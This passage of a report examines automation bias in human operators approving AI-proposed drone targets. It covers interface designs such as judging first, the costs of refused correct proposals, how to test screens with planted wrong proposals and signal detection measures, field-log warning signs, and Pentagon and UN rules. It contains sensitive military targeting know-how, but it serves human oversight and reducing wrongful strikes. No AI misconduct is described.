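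The extra step added no measurable time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The radiologists who judged first still felt that the AI slowed them down, rating its effect on their speed 2.5 out of 7, against 4.2 in the other group. They called it useful on 17% of images, against 36% in the other group. Some radiologists in both groups complained that they spent time looking for things the AI had flagged, then decided they weren't there.

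### Later tests of forced thinking

Later studies have been less encouraging. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that making people write their own answer before seeing the AI's did not offset the harm from the AI's errors, and that people found it too much work. They also relied on the AI more when the step was absent, perhaps to make up for the effort. If that carries over to targeting, a unit that requires operators to judge first on only some missions could see more wrong acceptances on the others. The researchers recommend forcing people to think only where the AI is not highly confident, but on a targeting screen that raises the decoy problem again.

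What the software shows after the operator's first answer can also undo the benefit of answering first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people answered first and then read an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who had seen an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers think that explanations aimed at a person's own answer were especially persuasive. So if the operator labels a vehicle a bus and the software labels it a troop carrier, the screen should show the disagreement without arguing for the software's label.

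*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a 373-person study of psychiatric decisions about patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced wrong acceptances only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Besides making acceptance harder, making the check easier might therefore also help, for example by zooming in automatically.

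Judging first probably reduces wrong acceptances in some settings, but nobody can predict by how much in a new one. All of these studies gave people far more time than a drone pilot has.

### Right proposals that operators refuse

The obvious objection is that every extra step also makes operators turn down right proposals, or lose them while they work. The calculated row from Buçinca's experiment suggests that this is true, since people followed about five points fewer of the right suggestions. (The West Point cadets judged first too, but the 44% refusal rate that Kahn and colleagues report has too many counting problems to help here.)

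Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often the software is right and how bad a wrong strike is. Suppose that a share p of proposals are right, and that the extra step lowers acceptance of right proposals by r points and of wrong ones by w points. With V and C again standing for the value of a right strike and the cost of a wrong one, the step pays when

(1 − p) × w × C > p × r × V, or C / V > (p × r) / ((1 − p) × w)

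In the meal experiment, r is 5 and w is 16. If 90% of proposals are right, the step is worthwhile when a wrong strike is at least about three times as bad as a right one is good. If 99% are right, a wrong strike must be at least about 31 times as bad. Over a road that civilians use, many people would put the ratio higher than either figure. Against attack drones in closed airspace, where p is high and a missed drone may hit a block of flats, the objection holds.

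Lost links raise the threshold further. If the step takes 1.3 seconds and so loses 6% of the strikes that operators would have approved, the threshold at p = 90% rises from about 3 to a little over 4. If 16% are lost, as when operators draw with a thumbstick, it rises to about 6. These figures are based on how people behaved when looking at photographs of food, so they only show how the factors trade off.

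The objection also depends on whether accepting or rejecting takes the extra work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to say that it was wrong. People who had to type rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right.

Beck and colleagues stress that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to type, but in their data wrongful rejections of correct figures fell by at least as much. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, although the difference was not reliable in their statistical model. Each person was scored on seven figures, four wrong and three right, so for accuracy to rise by two points while people accepted more wrong figures, wrongful rejections must have fallen by roughly five points or more.

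A targeting screen that asks for a reason only when the operator refuses would probably have the same effect, and operators would accept more proposals of every kind. That suits a designer who mainly fears algorithm aversion. A designer who mainly fears a wrong strike should require the extra work for acceptance and keep refusal to a single press. An organisation that wants to know why operators refuse can ask them after the flight.

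### Where each demand fits

When an interceptor is closing on an attack drone, requiring one press from the operator is probably enough, because a second would add delay and soon become a reflex.

The case for having the operator name the object is strongest when there are several seconds to decide and civilians may be present. The software can draw a neutral box around the object, hide its own label until the operator has answered, and hold the strike if the two answers differ. The operator then identifies the object independently, since a mistake there can kill the wrong people, but still gets the machine's help in finding it. Naming also works for objects the operator would never have spotted unaided. Full judging first does not, because an operator who sees nothing at two kilometres can only answer "nothing". This case is inferred from labelling and medical studies, and the size of the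 effect may not carry over.

Drawing a box is worth the time mainly when the tracker needs the object's size, or when several vehicles stand so close together that a click could be ambiguous. Adjusting a proposed box is harder to justify, since it can take longer than drawing and keeps the operator close to the machine's proposal. If the software needs a tighter box before it can track, it can compute one after the operator clicks.

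## Testing a screen before it is used

Experiments on other tasks can help a designer decide which screens are worth building, but they can't predict how many wrong targets operators will accept on a particular screen. To measure that, testers must give the finished screen to its intended operators, mix wrong proposals with right ones, and count how many of each they accept.

### Setting up the test

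The participants should be operators from the units that will get the screen, and they should have finished their training on it. Otherwise the tester may mistake trouble using the controls for bad judgement. The choice of participants matters, as West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as young civilians who saw the same aircraft pictures. In their paper comparing Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues conclude from accidents with Tesla's driver assistance that users should have to meet a standard for understanding the system. Meeting such a standard would be a sensible condition for taking part in a test.

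Testers should run the screen in the mode the unit will use. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target. A test in one mode is weak evidence about the other, so a unit that changes modes needs a new test.

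The video should come from the drone's own camera, at realistic distances and with the interference of a real radio link. Participants also need the other parts of the operator's job, such as a briefing, radio messages and a second task that competes for their attention. Before the test, people with better pictures or reports from the ground should establish which objects are valid targets. Some scenes should contain a valid target that the machine hasn't marked, because a test made up only of proposals can't reveal omission errors.

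Time limits in the test should match those in real flights. If operators usually have seven seconds before the link fails, each proposal should expire after seven seconds. The tester should count unanswered proposals separately, because they lapse when a strike requires the operator's consent but become strikes when the operator has to veto them.

The best wrong proposals to use in a test are mistakes the detector has already made on recorded video, since mistakes the tester invents may be easier to spot. Participants should know, as they would in service, that some proposals will be wrong, but not how many or when. The tester should note what could have revealed each error.

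| Wrong proposal | What could reveal it | What it means if the operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A box round a bush | A close look at the picture | The operator didn't look closely, or the picture was too poor |
| A friendly vehicle | A radio message | The operator missed or forgot the message |
| A farmer's truck, correctly labelled "truck" | The surroundings and the rules on valid targets | The operator checked the label but not whether the truck was a valid target |
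| An excellent decoy | Nothing the operator can see or hear | No screen that shows only this video could have prevented the error |

The tester should report the decoys separately, since they test the detector and the camera more than the screen.

A control group should watch the same video without any marks and choose its own targets. Suppose operators accept ten of 20 wrong proposals, and the control group picks six of the same 20 objects as targets. The marks then account for about four of the errors, and operators would probably have made the other six anyway. Without the control group, the tester would attribute all ten to the screen. The Tomahawk experiment had this problem with its wrong recommendations.

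The tester should randomly assign operators to the designs and show each group the same video. Having everyone try both designs requires fewer people, but an operator fooled by the first screen will look harder at the second. Trust can also carry over. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable automated system expected more of later ones. If there are too few operators for separate groups, half should start with each design, and nobody should see the same scene twice. An unaided practice round helps check that the groups are equally skilled.

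### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose two groups of operators judge 200 proposals each, 180 of them right and 20 wrong. One group uses screen A and the other screen B.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted, of 180 | 176 (98%) | 158 (88%) |
| Wrong proposals accepted, of 20 | 13 (65%) | 5 (25%) |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 183 (92%) | 173 (87%) |

Operators make more correct decisions with screen A, but only because nine in ten proposals are right, so operators who accept readily are usually correct. Compared with screen A, screen B prevents eight wrong acceptances but also loses 18 right ones.

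Signal detection theory can show whether B's operators are better at telling right proposals from wrong ones or just less willing to accept proposals. In its simplest model, each proposal gives the operator an impression of how much it looks like a valid target. These impressions vary, but right proposals look more convincing on average. The operator accepts a proposal when the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong proposals, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. At c = 0 the operator favors neither accepting nor rejecting, and a negative c means the operator accepts more proposals, both right and wrong.

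If H is the share of right proposals that operators accept and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

For screen A, z(0.978) is 2.01 and z(0.65) is 0.39, so d′ is about 1.6 and c is about −1.2. For screen B, z(0.878) is 1.16 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d′ is about 1.8 and c is about −0.25. The screens have similar sensitivity (d′) and differ mostly in how readily their operators accept a proposed target (c).

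The formulas also work in reverse. If Φ converts a position on the curve back into a share, then H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c). With the criterion of screen B's operators, screen A's operators would accept about 154 right proposals and six wrong ones, nearly the same as on screen B. So if a designer could make A's operators more cautious without changing the screen, the redesign might be unnecessary. A written reminder probably won't make them cautious enough, since the word "Verify" had no measurable effect on Skitka's students, but a stricter briefing would be easy to test with a third group.

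The criterion also shows what trade-off the operators made between the two errors. Accepting a proposal is worth the risk when the odds that it is right are higher than C / V, the cost of a wrong strike divided by the value of a right one. An operator whose line sits at c therefore behaves as if

C / V = p / (1 − p) × e^(c × d′)

where p is the share of proposals that are right. With p at 90%, screen A's operators behaved as if a wrong strike were only about 1.3 times as bad as a right one is good. For screen B, the ratio is 5.7. A commander who thinks that killing a family is far worse than missing a truck should find both numbers too low, though B's is closer.

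The model assumes that impressions from right and wrong proposals follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true of a particular detector's mistakes. It also fails when operators accept all or none of the proposals, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total.

### What 20 wrong proposals can prove

The 20 wrong proposals make most of these results very uncertain. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, which treat every judgement as independent.

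| | Screen A | Screen B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 94% to 99% | 82% to 92% | 5 to 16 points |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 43% to 82% | 11% to 47% | 9 to 62 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 to 2.3 | 1.2 to 2.5 | B between 0.7 lower and 1.2 higher |
| Criterion | −1.5 to −0.8 | −0.6 to 0.1 | B between 0.5 and 1.4 higher |

The test shows that operators accepted proposals more readily on screen A, but it can't show which screen better helps them tell right proposals from wrong ones. It also leaves unclear whether to switch to screen B. If the counts were exact, switching would be worthwhile when a wrong strike is more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as bad as a right one is good. That threshold could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10 across the interval for the gap in wrong acceptances, with the loss of right acceptances held at 10 points.

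A perfect score in a small test is also weak evidence. If operators refused all 20 wrong proposals, their true acceptance rate for wrong proposals could still be as high as 14%. The upper limit after zero errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of wrong proposals shown, so showing that operators accept fewer than 1% of them takes about 300, all refused.

To compare two good screens, a tester needs about 250 wrong proposals per screen for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 15% in the share of wrong proposals that operators accept. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong, that means 2,500 proposals per screen, or about 21 hours of work at one every 30 seconds. Twenty operators could do that in about an hour each.

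Even this is optimistic, because some operators are more careful than others. Each operator would judge about 12 wrong proposals, and if judgements by the same operator correlate at 0.1, the 250 judgements give about as much information as 116 independent ones. Recruiting more operators is therefore better than running longer sessions. The pictures also need to vary between operators. If everyone judges the same 12 wrong proposals, the test samples only 12 of the detector's possible mistakes, and one unusually good decoy could decide the result.

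### When errors are rarer in service

Testers have to plant wrong proposals often enough to measure how often operators accept them, but wrong proposals may be much rarer in service. Operators who see few errors have good reason to accept proposals more readily, so a test with many errors makes a screen look safer than it is.

Suppose screen B goes into service with a better detector, and only 1% of its proposals are wrong, compared with 10% in the test. The odds that a proposal is right rise from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. An operator who weighs the two errors as before should then lower the line by ln(11) / d′, or about 1.3, from −0.25 to −1.55. That operator would accept about 74% of wrong proposals, compared with 25% in the test. An operator who lowered the line only half as far would accept about 49%.

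A buyer who applied the test result to 1,000 proposals in service would expect two or three wrong acceptances, but the fully adjusted operator makes about seven, roughly three times as many. This is still fewer than the 25 per 1,000 in the test, and the adjustment is reasonable given how serious the operator considers each kind of error.

Sensitivity doesn't change in this calculation, so it is a better guide to service than the raw acceptance rates. The tester can also measure the shift by making 10% of proposals wrong for one group and 2% for another. If the second group accepts a much larger share of its wrong proposals, the rate in service will probably be higher still. The tester could instead give each of many operators a long run of correct proposals and then a wrong one, as Manzey and colleagues did after 18 correct diagnoses. This measures how people respond to a first failure, but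 each operator supplies only one data point.

Test sessions should also give operators no more feedback than a mission does. A "wrong target" message after each mistake would make them more careful than they will be on a mission, where the video ends at impact.

### Steady accuracy and long use

The pattern of a detector's errors matters as well as their number. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They may be right, and wrong advice also harmed the performance of Rovira's participants more when the aid was more reliable. But an aid that is sometimes poor is also less accurate on average, so the comparison doesn't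 separate the effect of steady accuracy from that of overall accuracy.

At least one group of test operators should work with a detector whose accuracy stays steady throughout. If a session mixes clear daytime video with murky night video to cover all conditions, the detector's accuracy varies from minute to minute, which may keep operators alert. A unit that flies only on clear days would see a steadily accurate detector and might check it less.

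Reliance may also grow over weeks. Some of the evidence comes from cars. Kahn and colleagues describe an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot before the first fatal American accident involving it in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while busy with emails and calls. One email is weak evidence, but Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who learned an assistance system only by using it began to misuse or misunderstand it after a few encounters.

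The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show such a change. A tester can look for it by bringing the same operators back after a month of normal use and testing them on new video with the same share of wrong proposals. A comparison group that has had the training but not the month of use would show whether any change comes from practice with the machine or from familiarity with the test.

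A screen that has been changed to reduce the problem should be tested again. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature if drivers repeatedly failed to pay attention. The following April, the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. Tesla's experience gives no reason to assume that adding a warning will work.

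### Students and speed

Students are easier to recruit than drone crews, and most experiments in this field used them. Students may accept more wrong proposals than crews would because they lack the knowledge to spot them, or fewer because they haven't spent months watching a detector succeed and nobody will blame them for letting a target escape. Testers can use students to find confusing buttons or drop the worst of six designs, but not to reliably estimate how often soldiers will accept a wrong target.

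Measuring only how quickly operators approve proposals is a more serious mistake, because operators who approve without checking are the fastest. In the Tomahawk experiment, the ranking clearly saved time, but students decided just as quickly when it was wrong as when it was right. A test of speed alone would have made the ranking look like a success.

Organisations also tend to publish figures on speed and staffing. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software. With it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large gain if the targets were right, but these figures don't show how many wrong proposals the 20 people refused. A tester should report the time taken separately for right proposals accepted, right ones refused,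 wrong ones accepted and wrong ones refused. If wrong proposals take no longer than right ones, operators may not be checking.

### What field records can show

Once a screen is in use, nobody knows at the moment of approval which proposals are wrong. The software's records therefore can't directly give the separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong proposals, but they can still show that something has changed. For each proposal, the software should record the picture, the label, the score, the software version, when the box appeared and what the operator did.

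Time to confirm is the easiest measure to track. If operators took about three seconds in the test and a unit's median falls to 1.4 seconds by its eighth week, the operators may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking the targets. A simulator session with planted errors can show which.

An operator may refuse no proposals simply by chance. On screen A, operators refused 11 of 200 proposals, or 5.5%. At that rate, an operator has about a 6% chance of refusing none of 50 proposals, and in a unit of 20 such operators there is a 70% chance that at least one will accept all 50. On screen B, where operators refused 18.5%, no refusals in 50 would be very unlikely and worth investigating. Commanders shouldn't set a target for refusals, because operators can meet it by refusing at random.

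If the screen lets operators change boxes and labels, a lack of changes is also a warning. If 8% of labels were wrong in the test, 500 proposals should contain about 40 wrong labels, so a log with no corrections suggests that operators aren't reading the labels. It may also mean that correcting a label takes so long that they refuse the proposal instead, so the reviewer should look at the refusals too.

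The best check is to review a random sample of past proposals against better evidence, such as later reconnaissance pictures. The sample should include refused proposals as well as accepted ones, because a review of strikes alone would miss the valid targets that operators turned down.

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

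### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, reissued in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, so it applies to most of the screens discussed so far. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, so that they can make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets. It also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain. The 2012 version already required an understandable interface, traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

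Both versions call for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. As Just Security points out, that phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

The directive's wording may have changed or may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews. That deadline fell in September 2026, so anyone writing a specification should check which version is in force before quoting it.

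The Pentagon's general human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, sets criteria for such things as the size and spacing of controls and the legibility of displays. These help operators read the screen and press the right button, but an operator who does both can still accept a wrong target.

Congress may add requirements that are closer to a test. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft in June that would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's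 funding by two thirds. The text was still a committee draft. The records would help a reviewer only if they included what the operator did as well as what the software proposed.

### What the UN texts say on automation bias

International texts mention automation bias by name. Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel to reduce the risk of it. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The group's provisional text of May 2025, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, included a call for states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

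That text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is the experts' working draft of 18 December, and it states that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a later meeting. The final report is the better source for the group's wording on automation bias, because members were still changing the text in the last session. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are the properties that a tester would most need a supplier to document.

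The report isn't binding. Turkey, for instance, stated for the record that the report's elements create no new legal obligations, as another United Nations transcript shows. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that arms-producing states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed them, and the convention needs everyone's agreement.

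None of the requirements described here limits how many wrong proposals operators may accept or specifies how many a test must contain. Screen A could be readily understandable to trained operators who had all taken a course on automation bias, and they could still accept 65% of its wrong proposals. A buyer can set these numbers in the contract, for example by requiring that the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of wrong proposals accepted stay below 30%. In a test with 100 wrong proposals, a screen would then pass if operators accepted no more than about 20. The contract also needs a minimum acceptance rate for right proposals, because otherwise a screen on which operators refuse everything would pass.
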